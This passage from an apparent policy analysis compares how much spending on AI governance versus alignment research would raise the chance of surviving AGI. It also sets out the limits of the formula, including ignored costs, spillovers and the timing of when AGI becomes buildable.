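| 2045 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A project that raised *a* by one point whatever the date would add about 0.72 points to the overall chance of survival, and one that did the same for *g* would add 0.68. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the numbers used to calculate it.

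The formula counts only survival. It treats a regime that never lets anyone build AGI as a complete success, although people would lose all of AGI's benefits, and it leaves out the state risk of a long halt. It also treats *g* and *a* as if people could change them separately. A test that showed a model was dangerous might raise both. Alignment research with a large capability spillover could lower both by leaving less time.

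The most important omission is the cost of gaining each point. If $10 million would raise *g* by half a point but *a* by only a tenth of a point, governance would be four to six times as good a use of the money at every date in the table. If the costs were reversed, alignment would be just as clearly the better use. Nobody knows these costs well, and they depend on the date. Money spent on persuading Congress to halt AI is unlikely to raise *g* much if AGI becomes buildable in 2028, while Trump can still veto a bill, but it could raise *g* far more if AGI becomes buildable in 2045.
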